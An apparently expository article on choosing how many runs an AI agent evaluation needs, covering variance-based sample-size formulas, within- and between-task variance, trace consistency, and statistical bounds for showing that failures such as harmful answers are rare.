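# Setting the number of evaluation runs from measured variance

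## Why evaluations are repeated and how fixed formulas set the number of runs

An evaluation measures what an AI system can do, or how it tends to behave, by giving it test problems and scoring the results. Many of the systems that evaluators now test are agents, which are language models running inside a program that lets them run commands, open web pages or edit files over many steps until they finish or give up. An agent often gets different scores when it attempts the same problem twice, so evaluators repeat their tests and average the scores. They usually fix the number of runs in advance with a statistical formula that depends on how much the scores vary. Since this is unknown before testing begins, evaluators commonly assume the largest variation that the scoring scale allows. An adaptive method measures the variation instead, and uses fewer runs when the results are consistent.

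A *task* is one test problem, and a *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks. A *run* is one complete execution of the system on one task, and it yields one score. A *sweep* is one run of every task in a benchmark. The *pass rate* is the share of runs that would succeed if an evaluator repeated the test indefinitely.

### How much identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each at random from the probable options, and each token influences the ones that follow. In an agent the differences compound, because a small change of wording early on can change which file the agent opens, and so everything it sees afterwards. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one model on the same coding task that were identical for the first 93 tokens and differed at the 94th. One run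 then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

Both runs used temperature 0, a setting at which the model always takes its most probable token and should in theory repeat itself exactly. In practice, small numerical differences on the servers can change which token it picks. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the quantity being measured without reducing the noise. In one pair of configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, with the same spread between sweeps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to reduce variance.

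Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation between runs but doesn't eliminate it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve configurations ten times on the full SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Each configuration's best and worst benchmark scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores on a single task can vary far more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another, while a second model scored 0.10 in all three runs.

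Noise on this scale can reverse a ranking. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each of six agent–model pairings 52 times on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the spread between the six pairings' averages. When two pairings were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports a smaller case in which one configuration initially led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks and by 0.300 on one of them. After three runs per configuration, the lead on the family was 0.0035 and the lead on that one task was zero.

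### From variance to a number of runs

The *variance* of a score, written σ², is the average squared distance between the score and its long-run mean. Its square root, σ, is the standard deviation, which has the same units as the score. Suppose an evaluator reports the mean score of n independent runs, each with variance σ². Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the scores has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the mean has variance σ²/n. The square root of that, σ/√n, is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the reported mean and the long-run mean.

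When n is reasonably large, the errors in the mean approximately follow a normal distribution, which has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Miller therefore computes a 95% confidence interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. In Jarmak's rerun, the interval for the lead went from −0.0005 to +0.0074, which includes zero, so the data did not establish that either configuration was better.

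The distance from the estimate to either end of the interval is the *half-width*, h. With z standing for 1.96, or for whatever multiplier suits another level of confidence,

h = zσ/√n, and therefore n = z²σ²/h².

The number of runs is proportional to the variance and inversely proportional to the square of the half-width, so halving the half-width takes four times as many runs. The derivation assumes that runs are independent and have a common variance. This assumption fits one task run n times well, but it fits a benchmark of many tasks, each run several times, less well because the tasks also differ in difficulty.

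The variance of pass/fail scores depends only on the pass rate, p. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the mean score is p. The mean of the squared scores is also p, because squaring 0 or 1 does not change it. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is p − p², or p(1−p). This equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so it never exceeds 1/4 and reaches 1/4 only when the system passes half the time. The variance is zero if the system always passes or always fails. Partial-credit scores between 0 and 1 also have a maximum variance of 1/4, because scores in that range are most spread out when half are 0 and half are 1.

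The formula is circular because it requires σ², which depends on p, the quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate. The standard workaround is to assume p = 1/2, accept the resulting variance of 1/4, and do however many runs the formula then gives.

### The price of assuming the worst

For a target of ±5 percentage points at 95% confidence, h = 0.05. With the worst-case variance of 0.25, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2, which rounds up to 385 runs. If the evaluator already knew that the pass rate was 95%, the variance would be 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the formula would give 73 runs.

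A more cautious evaluator may want a guarantee that does not lean on the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, supplies one for any independent scores that stay within a known range. For scores between 0 and 1 it reads

P(|mean of n runs − true mean| ≥ h) ≤ 2 exp(−2nh²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives ln(40)/(2h²) = 737.8, or 738 runs. (For a scale running from a to b, h is first divided by b − a.) The inequality holds for every number of runs and every shape of distribution, but it requires nearly twice as many runs. Because it doesn't contain σ, it gives 738 runs both for a system that passes every time and for one that passes half the time.

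| Assumption | Variance used | Runs for ±5 points at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding: scores lie between 0 and 1 | none | 738 |
| Normal formula, worst case | 0.25 | 385 |
| Normal formula, pass rate of 80% | 0.16 | 246 |
| Normal formula, pass rate of 95% | 0.0475 | 73 |

Adaptive methods try to save the 312 runs between 385 and 73, about four-fifths of the total. However, 73 is slightly too low. *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, notes that counts of successes follow the binomial distribution, then substitutes the normal curve. That approximation works badly here because, at a pass rate of 95%, 73 runs contain fewer than four failures on average. An exact binomial calculation shows that the usual interval, computed from the observed pass rate, would contain the true rate only about 88% of the time. The evaluator therefore has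 to add back some of the 312 runs or use a better interval.

### Comparing two versions

Many evaluations test whether a new version of a system is better or worse than the old one. The test can give a false alarm by showing a difference where none exists. The *significance level*, α, is the rate of false alarms the evaluator will tolerate, usually 5%. The test can also miss a real difference. *Power*, written 1 − β, is the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size δ, and 80% is a common target.

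Bjarnason and colleagues derive the required number of runs in a few steps. If each version's mean comes from n runs with variance σ², the difference between the means has variance 2σ²/n and standard error σ√(2/n). The test reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds z_α of these standard errors. For the gap to clear that threshold with the desired power, the true difference must lie a further z_β standard errors beyond it. So δ = (z_α + z_β)σ√(2/n), which rearranges to

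n per version = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ²/δ².

At the 5% level, z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test, which checks for change in either direction, and 1.645 for a one-sided test, which checks for change in only one direction, such as a decline. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84. At the worst-case variance, a two-sided test for a 5-point difference with this power takes 1,570 runs of each version, or 3,140 in total. That is about eight times the number needed to measure one system to within ±5 points. With 100 runs of each version, the smallest difference the test detects with 80% power is about 20 points.

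Using measured variances changes these numbers a great deal. Bjarnason and colleagues apply the formula by treating each sweep of 500 tasks as one observation. The median standard deviation between sweeps in their data was 1.5 points, at which detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 sweeps per agent and detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine. At the lowest standard deviation they saw, 0.7 points, detecting a 1-point improvement takes eight sweeps. An evaluator who plans for the median when the system's standard deviation is that low would make 18,000 task runs per agent when 4,000 would be enough. On their single task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that detecting the differences they observed between agents takes roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing.

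### What a run costs

Agent runs in 2026 cost from a few cents to thousands of dollars each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $3.26 a run across agents on repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a range of $0.08 to $32. In *Video2World* (2026), where coding agents build interactive simulations from video, the two most expensive models cost about $14 a run. At that price, the 385 runs of the worst-case formula cost $5,390, the 73 runs cost $1,022, and the two-version comparison costs about $44,000. The evaluation organisation METR allowed agents up to $10,000 per run on one long research task, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

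Repeating an evaluation multiplies its cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs without repeats, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that making eight runs instead of one would raise the cost to about $320,000. Such costs keep the number of runs per task well below what the formulas require. METR makes six runs per task, about 1,000 per model, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the whole process takes one to two weeks or more, including restarts and checks for cheating. In the worst case, six runs estimate a single task's pass rate only to within about ±40 percentage points, but METR's headline figure is usable because it pools more than a hundred tasks.

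### Two ways to adapt

An evaluator who fixes the number of runs in advance cannot shift effort to where the results are most uncertain. In *Optimal stopping*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that estimates for some combinations of model and task become precise after a handful of runs while others need many more, so a fixed plan may keep sampling the first group and run out of budget for the second. For example, when *AgentLens* (2026) ran one model on a coding benchmark five times, 15 of the 32 test points passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 gave mixed results.

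Evaluators can use measured variance to set the number of runs in two broad ways. The first is to estimate the variance from a pilot batch of runs, then use the formula to fix the total. Jarmak recommends this and adds a safety margin, because a small pilot can understate the variance. The second is to check the results after every run or batch and stop once they are precise enough, as AISI's software tool optstop does. Repeated checking requires a stopping rule designed for it, because the 95% coverage of an ordinary confidence interval assumes that the evaluator chose the number of runs without looking at the scores.

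Both strategies depend on a variance measured from only a few runs, which can be inaccurate. A system with a true pass rate of 80% on a task will pass all of its first five runs about one time in three. The measured variance is then zero, and the formula, applied literally, gives no further runs.

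## Which variance the number of runs can reduce

An overall success rate can be steady across repeats even when results on individual tasks vary. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, the overall rate moved by less than one percentage point over three repeats of the whole evaluation. Yet rerunning the same model on the same task, inside the same surrounding program, changed the outcome in 21 to 22% of cases. More repeats would therefore do little to improve an estimate of the overall rate on those tasks, but three repeats give rather little information about how often a model can do one particular task.

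Steadiness can also refer to an agent's behavior, regardless of its score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how consistent an agent is across runs in its results, the steps it takes, and the time and money it uses. An evaluator who reports average cost needs the variance of the cost, which may be far larger or smaller than the variance of the pass/fail results needed for a pass rate.

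### Variation within tasks and between tasks

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and the system attempts each one K times. Each task has a long-run average score, which for pass/fail scoring is its pass rate. The *within-task variance*, σ²_within, is the variance of a task's scores across repeated runs, averaged over the tasks. The *between-task variance*, σ²_between, is the variance of the tasks' long-run averages, which differ because some tasks are harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the uncertainty from these two sources prediction noise and data noise, respectively.

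The mean of K runs on one task has that task's variance divided by K. The benchmark score is the average of N such means, which divides the variance by N again. For a fixed set of tasks, then,

variance of the score = σ²_within/(NK).

If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, a different sample would have had a different average difficulty. This adds σ²_between/N, so for conclusions about the whole pool

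variance of the score = (σ²_between + σ²_within/K)/N.

Both formulas assume that runs are independent. A server fault that affects one whole sweep would violate this assumption. K divides only the within-task part, so repeating the same tasks more times can never reduce the second variance below σ²_between/N.

Take 100 tasks, with σ²_between = 0.16 and σ²_within = 0.04. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

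| Design | Total runs | For new tasks of the same kind | For these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 tasks, 2 runs each | 200 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 500 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 500 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Five times as many runs more than halve the error for these 100 tasks but barely change it for new tasks. Using the same 500 runs on 500 different tasks would have more than halved both errors. If the system got the same result every time it ran a given task, one run per task would be enough to measure its performance on these 100 tasks. The error for new tasks would still be 4.0 points, and reducing it would require more tasks.

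Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for a fixed budget in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. If the total number of runs, NK, is fixed, σ²_within/(NK) is fixed too, so only adding tasks can lower the standard error. In their example, where the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than spreading them over 10. Extra repeats are the best use of the budget only when no more tasks are available.

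### What the pooled formula gets wrong

For pass/fail scores the two variances have a fixed sum. A task with pass rate p has variance p − p², and the variance of the pass rates across tasks is the average of p² minus P², where P is the overall pass rate. When these are added, the p² terms cancel and leave P − P², so

σ²_within + σ²_between = P(1 − P).

The total is therefore the familiar outcome variance, and the overall pass rate does not determine how it divides. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, reports success rates of 58.9% and 59.4% for two models over three runs of 73 tasks. The first model passed 37 tasks in all three runs and the second passed 31. These totals mean that the first model's outcome varied between runs on at most 18 tasks and the second's on at least 19. A formula based on the pass rate alone would give the same number of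 runs for both.

Treating all NK runs as independent draws gives a variance of P(1−P)/(NK). This is correct for new tasks if each task is run only once, but with repeated runs it is wrong for both new and existing tasks. In the example above, five runs of each task give a pooled standard error of 2.0 points, but the correct values are 4.1 for new tasks and 0.9 for the existing ones.

Mustahsan and colleagues list the pooled formula among their recommended methods, but their own results show that it can make the interval much too narrow. They ran GPT-4o 64 times on each of 53 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and it answered 22.7% correctly. Pooling those 3,392 runs would give an interval of about ±1.4 points. The interval they report is ±8.7 points, because there were only 53 questions.

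Running every task twice and counting disagreements gives a simple estimate of the within-task variance. Two runs of a task with pass rate p disagree with probability 2p(1−p), which is twice the task's variance. The 21.4% disagreement rate in *MultiVerse* therefore implies a within-task variance of about 0.107. The overall rate averages this noise over 23,760 combinations of model, surrounding program and task, which leaves a standard error of about 0.2 points. Each of the 240 smaller groups of results contains only 99 of those combinations on average, so its standard error is about 3.3 points. This is consistent with the best and worst of three runs differing by at least five points in 148 of the groups.

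### Choosing the question first

The choice between the two formulas depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. A developer who checks every release against the same suite, or a safety team that cares about twelve particular scenarios, can use the formula for fixed tasks. A claim that a model is good at software repair needs the formula that includes between-task variance, which adaptive stopping on repeats can't remove. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* argues that most evaluations are of this second kind, since people care about the ability and not the specific questions.

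Repeated runs help more when comparing two versions than when scoring one. If both versions attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract the scores task by task, which largely cancels the differences in difficulty. Suppose each version has the variances from the worked example and the new version improves every task by the same amount. The standard error of the difference is then 2.8 points with one run per task and 1.3 with five. If each version had its own sample of 100 tasks, the standard error would be 6.3 points with one run per task. Real improvements are uneven, so some between-task variance remains, but much less than in a single score.

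Many evaluations also have more than two levels. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe repeats within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains. Their software fits a statistical model that estimates the variation at each level. They warn that averaging the repeats first, as simpler tests require, discards information about how much they varied.

### A coding agent that repeats itself

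Data from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) show how much the distinction can save. Nguyen ran an unchanged coding agent, built on the small model Gemma 4 E4B, on the same 128 software repair tasks in two separate sessions. The agent attempted each task four times per session. Over the eight runs, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. Only the other 35 gave different results from one run to the next.

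The score was steadier than its pass rate suggests because so few tasks varied. The agent solved 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. The binomial formula, which pools the 512 runs of a session, gives a standard deviation of 1.75 percentage points. Nguyen instead estimated the standard deviation from the variation within tasks and got 1.01 points. The second variance is 34% of the first, so about 174 runs would have given the precision for which the binomial formula requires 512. Runs come in whole sweeps of 128, and two sweeps, or 256 runs, would have given a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

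That saving applies to these 128 tasks. The same figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.05 and a between-task variance of about 0.10. If the tasks were an independent random sample, the standard error for new tasks would be about 3.5 points after one sweep and 3.0 after four. The true error is probably larger because, as Nguyen notes, tasks from one code repository tend to succeed and fail together, so the 128 tasks provide less information than 128 independent ones would.

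The evidence for the 1.01-point figure is fairly good but not extensive. The two sessions differed by 1.17 points, well within the range expected from that figure, but a single difference is a weak check. The labels on individual tasks are less reliable. A task that the agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs, so some of the 83 are probably solvable. Such errors have little effect on a variance averaged over all the tasks, because tasks that happened to vary less than usual are balanced by others that happened to vary more. They matter a good deal if the evaluator uses the record to decide that a particular task needs no further runs. AISI's optstop makes stopping decisions for both single tasks and whole benchmarks, and the risk is greater for single tasks.

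### Intraclass correlation

Evaluators sometimes summarise the split between the two variances with the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC:

ICC = σ²_between/(σ²_between + σ²_within).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in single-run scores due to differences between tasks. An ICC of 1 means every run of a task gives the same score, and an ICC near 0 means knowing the task barely helps predict the score. In the worked example, the ICC is 0.16/0.20, or 0.8.

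*PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an ICC of 0.93 for a model run three times on 26 engineering design tasks, scored from 0 to 1. The mean score was 0.316, with a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for these 26 tasks. When the interval also allowed for the choice of tasks, it was 0.230 to 0.400, about eight times as wide. A fourth run of every task would have narrowed the first interval slightly and left the second almost unchanged.

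The first interval is slightly too narrow. Momeni and colleagues computed it by resampling the three runs they had for each task, which reproduces only two-thirds of the variance estimated from those runs. Applying the fixed-task formula to the published scores gives about ±0.013 instead of ±0.011. Three of the 26 tasks account for roughly 70% of the within-task variance. One of these, an eight-channel optical device, scored 0.340, 0.117 and 0.000 in its three runs. Three other tasks scored zero every time, so they contributed nothing to the within-task variance or the mean.

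The ICC is a poor guide to the number of runs, because it depends on how varied the tasks are as well as on how steady the system is. GPT-5 appears less consistent than GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, although Mustahsan and colleagues found a higher ICC for it (0.629 against 0.304) and took this as a sign of greater consistency. Combining the reported ICCs with the between-task variances of 0.160 for GPT-5 and 0.019 for GPT-4o gives within-task variances of about 0.094 and 0.044, so GPT-5 would need about twice as many runs per question for the same precision. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of the questions correctly, and its ICC was low because it failed nearly all of them nearly all the time, which left little difference between tasks.

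Few repeats also tend to inflate this ICC. For GPT-4o on the same questions, it fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate the between-task variance from each task's average. With only two runs, those averages still contain a lot of run-to-run noise, which the estimate includes as between-task variance. Momeni and colleagues use a version of the ICC that subtracts this noise.

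The outcome consistency score in Rabanser and colleagues is more directly useful for planning. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², which equals 1 − 4p(1−p), and average over tasks. The score is therefore 1 − 4σ²_within, and it doesn't depend on whether the tasks differ in difficulty. A score of 0.84, for example, corresponds to σ²_within = 0.04. Because they estimate p from five runs, the variance recovered this way is on average a fifth too low, and multiplying it by 5/4 corrects that.

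### Steady behaviour and steady scores

An agent's *trace* is the record of what it did in a run: the tools it called, the steps it took, how long it ran and what it spent. Traces hold far more information than a single pass or fail, and methods such as AgentAssay include a measure of how much they vary. However, trace variance is not a reliable guide to whether an agent is stable enough to need fewer runs, because traces can vary widely while outcomes stay the same, and outcomes can vary while traces barely change.

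An agent can take nearly the same steps on every run and still get different scores if the result depends on one uncertain final step. For example, it could order the same medical tests each time but waver between two diagnoses. Its steps before the diagnosis would then be of little use in predicting whether it passed. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, report a pattern consistent with this. They trained classifiers to predict success from an agent's actions and observations, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best classifiers reached 0.88 to 0.95 on customer service and function-calling tasks but only 0.78 to 0.87 on medical tasks graded by the diagnosis. Other features of the medical tasks could also explain the gap.

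A small difference between runs can change the score. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) describes two runs of a desktop agent that shared their first four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores. A delay in drawing the screen can be enough to send a click to the wrong place. Any measure that averages similarity over the whole trace would rate two long runs like these as close if they mostly matched, even though a single step led to opposite scores.

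Conversely, an agent that always passes has zero outcome variance, however much its traces vary. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office-style tasks. The agents' tool inputs varied considerably, and their final messages almost never matched word for word. Such differences need not affect the result. For example, a search for "alice" finds the same contact as a search for "Alice". Across tasks and models, input consistency had no detectable relationship with correctness. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) examined 1,294 successful runs of agents that operate graphical interfaces and found that 51% contained at least one wrong turn or unproductive loop.

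Traces weakly predict correctness. Yagubyan found that when an agent called the same tools in the same order across runs, it was correct 90% of the time, compared with 61% when the order varied more. But the correlation was only 0.32, so the similarity of tool sequences accounted for about a tenth of the variation in correctness. It is useful for finding tasks that deserve a closer look, but much too weak a predictor to replace the variance of the scores in a sample-size formula.

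Consistent behaviour is not evidence of success. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), 61 pairings of a model with a hard question produced consistent behaviour, and 52 of them were scored as wrong. Steady failure and steady success both have low outcome variance, so the evaluator can measure either with few repeats.

When an evaluator wants to report a property of the trace, such as cost, the variance of that property determines how many runs are needed. Suppose an agent passes every run, so its pass rate doesn't vary, but the standard deviation of its cost per run is half the mean. Estimating the average cost to within ±10% then takes (1.96 × 0.5/0.1)², or about 96 runs. Costs have no natural upper limit, so the worst-case variance of 1/4 doesn't apply to them and the evaluator has to measure the spread.

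## When a stable system needs fewer runs and when it does not

A system that fails one run in a thousand has an outcome variance of about 0.001, which is 1/250 of the worst case. The sample-size formula therefore requires only two runs to estimate its pass rate to within ±5 percentage points. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand runs, however, takes 2,995 runs with no failures. Low variance reduces the number of runs needed for the estimate but not the number needed to show that failures are rare, so an evaluator has to decide which of the two the evaluation is for before planning fewer runs.

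### Estimating an average

For a fixed half-width, the number of runs needed is proportional to the variance. Suppose a partial-credit score has a standard deviation of 0.05 around a mean of 0.6. Four runs are then enough to estimate the mean to within 0.05, whereas the worst-case formula gives 385.

Pass/fail scores on a single task allow a smaller reduction in runs, because the pass rate determines the variance. Between pass rates of 30% and 70%, the variance is at least 0.21, so using the true variance cuts the 385 runs by at most 16%. At a 90% pass rate, the formula gives 139 runs. A single pass/fail task therefore needs far fewer runs only when the system nearly always passes or nearly always fails. But a benchmark score can vary little between runs at any level, because an agent may always pass some tasks and always fail the rest.

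### Detecting a change between versions

The number of runs per version, 2(z_α + z_β)²σ²/δ², is also proportional to the variance, and it is inversely proportional to the square of the change to be detected, δ. Doubling that change or halving the standard deviation therefore cuts the number of runs to a quarter. A stricter significance level or higher power requires more runs. In the figures from Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 1-point difference at the median standard deviation takes 36 sweeps per agent at the 5% significance level and 53 at 1%. For a 2-point difference, raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the number of sweeps from 9 to 15.

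Their figure of eight sweeps for the steadiest agent is probably too low. It uses the lowest of twelve standard deviations, each estimated from only ten sweeps, and the lowest of twelve noisy estimates tends to be an underestimate. If that agent's true standard deviation were 1.0 point, the comparison would need 16 sweeps.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, applied the same formula to methods that improve an agent automatically. Most of these methods have a language model rewrite the agent's prompts, notes or code over several rounds and keep the versions that score higher. Because a method produces a different agent each time, one repetition means evolving a new agent from the start and then scoring it with one sweep of the test tasks. Across 171 published results, the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and the middle half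 of the margins lay between 1.2 and 6.6. The repetitions per method needed to detect such margins, at 5% significance and 80% power, are:

| Benchmark | Test tasks | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 281 | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | 148 | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 67 | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 53 | 181 | 23 | 6 |

SpreadsheetBench looks by far the most stable of the four benchmarks, mainly because it averages over the most tasks. On every benchmark, a 1.2-point margin takes between about 9,300 and 11,100 task runs (repetitions multiplied by the number of test tasks). An evaluator who chose SpreadsheetBench for its steady scores would need about as many task runs as one who chose Terminal-Bench, but would evolve far fewer agents.

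The variance in this table comes from noise in each evolved agent's score and from differences between the agents that a method produces. Scoring the same agent again reduces only the noise. With many sweeps per agent, the 23 repetitions needed for a 3.4-point margin on Terminal-Bench would fall to about three. On ALFWorld, the 19 repetitions would fall only to about nine, because the agents differ more there.

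High scores bring lower variance, but they also leave less room for improvement. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, an agent that passed 66.8% of tasks had a standard deviation of 3.7 points between sweeps. Agents evolved from it by one method passed 98.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Halving the failures would gain the weaker agent 16.6 points and the stronger ones 0.75. If the variance stayed the same after the improvement, the formula would give one sweep per version for the weaker agent and 28 for the stronger ones. Zeng and colleagues found that evaluation noise shrank for stronger models mainly where success rates were close to the ceiling. On Terminal-Bench, where agents still had much room to improve, the median noise stayed at 3.5 to 4.0 points for all three models tested.

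A new version can also be less stable than the old one. When the two variances differ, σ²_old + σ²_new replaces 2σ² in the formula. An old version that has always passed adds nothing to this sum, but a fault in the new version may make it fail occasionally, and the old results contain no information about that. Suppose the old version never fails and a fault lowers the pass rate to 90%. Sixteen runs of the new version have an 81% chance of including at least one failure. If the fault lowers the pass rate to 99%, the same chance requires about 160 runs.

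### Showing that failures are rare

Safety tests often look for behaviour that should almost never happen, such as an agent deleting files without permission. The evaluator hopes to see no failures and wants to know what that result would prove.

Suppose the system fails each run independently with probability q. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. A failure rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time is hard to reconcile with one, so the evaluator can rule it out at 95% confidence. The highest rate that survives satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

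upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Claiming with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below q takes at least n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q) runs, all without a failure. That is 59 clean runs for a rate below 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that such bounds go back at least to Clopper and Pearson in 1934.

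This derivation does not use the variance. Every clean record has a measured variance of zero, whether it contains five runs or five thousand, so the variance cannot separate a system that never fails from one that fails 1% of the time. The second system still produces 100 clean runs in a row about 37% of the time. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses this comparison to prove a result about bounds that adjust to the measured variance. If a rule for declaring a system safe must control its error rate for every distribution of scores between 0 and 1, it has to keep a positive margin even when the measured variance is zero. The ordinary formula gives a margin of zero in that case.

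Allowing one failure raises the number of runs required to 93 for the claim "below 5%" and to 473 for "below 1%". The evaluator has to decide how many failures to allow before testing begins, because extending a test only after it has gone badly gives the system extra chances to pass.

These numbers limit what common safety benchmarks can show. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight suites of prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a model. Seven contain at least 299 prompts, enough for a clean result (no harmful answers) to support a claim that the rate of harmful answers is below 1%. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57%. But a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would still get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time, and on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73% of the time. Even the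 largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to establish a rate below 0.1%.

The bound also applies only to the kind of runs the evaluator made. Running one prompt 299 times can support a claim about that prompt. Running a fair sample of 299 different prompts once each supports a claim about the average prompt in the pool they came from. Neither result covers an attacker who keeps searching for a prompt that works.

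### Absolute and relative precision

An evaluator may want to estimate a failure rate to within a fixed margin, such as ±5 points (*absolute* precision), or to within a fraction of its own value, such as half, which would be 1% ± 0.5% (*relative* precision). As failures become rarer, absolute precision requires fewer runs, while relative precision requires more.

For absolute precision, n = z²q(1 − q)/h², which shrinks towards zero along with q. For relative precision, the half-width is a fraction r of the rate. Substituting h = rq gives

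n = z²(1 − q)/(r²q),

which grows roughly as 1/q. At 95% confidence the formulas give:

| True failure rate | Variance | Runs for ±5 points | Runs for ± half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 385 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 139 | 139 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 16 | 1,522 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 2 | 15,352 |

The small numbers in the third column are calculated correctly but are too small to rely on. A system that fails 1% of the time has about an 85% chance of passing all sixteen runs, and the usual confidence interval then has zero width. In the last column, multiplying n by q gives about 15 whenever failures are rare, so the evaluator has to keep running the test until it has produced roughly 15 failures, which takes a long time.

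The kind of precision needed depends on what someone will do with the result. A failure rate estimate of "between 0 and 5%" may be good enough for choosing between two coding assistants, but it is nearly useless for a system that will run a million times, where a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures and 1% means 10,000. Safety tests of rare misbehaviour usually need relative precision, or at least an upper bound well below 1%, so low outcome variance in these tests is a sign that they will need many runs.

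### Deciding whether a system clears a threshold

Sometimes the evaluator needs only a yes or no, such as whether an agent passes at least 80% of its runs. If the true pass rate is p and the threshold is t, the number of runs depends on the distance between them as well as on the variance. The reasoning is the same as for comparing two versions, except that the threshold is a fixed number with no sampling error of its own. The one-sided formula is

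n = [z_α√(t(1 − t)) + z_β√(p(1 − p))]²/(p − t)².

A system that truly passes 95% of the time needs about 32 runs to show that it exceeds a threshold of 80%, at 5% significance and 80% power. At a true pass rate of 90% it needs about 83 runs, at 85% about 370, and at 82% about 2,400. From 95% to 82%, the outcome variance roughly triples while the number of runs rises 75-fold, so most of the increase comes from the smaller gap between the pass rate and the threshold.

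Low variance does little to reduce the number of runs needed when the threshold is high. A system that passes 99.5% of the time has a variance of only 0.005, but showing that it beats a threshold of 99% takes about 2,000 runs. A test that requires 299 runs without a failure would reject this system 78% of the time, although its failure rate is half the permitted 1%.

Evaluators do not know p in advance, so they usually plan for the smallest margin that matters to them. A fixed plan uses the same number of runs on clear cases as on close ones. With the sequential probability ratio test, evaluators weigh the evidence after every run and can stop much sooner on the clear cases.

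For many safety prompts, a few runs are enough to tell whether a model complies more than half the time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, varying the random seed and the temperature, and treated the majority label, such as refusal or compliance, as correct. A single response matched that label 92.5% of the time, and three responses per prompt were enough for 95% agreement. The paper's recommendation of at least three samples works for finding what a model usually does. It should not be applied to rare misbehaviour, because three clean runs rule out only failure rates above 63%. A prompt that draws out harmful content one time in five would normally count as safe under the majority rule.

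### Systems that repeat themselves exactly

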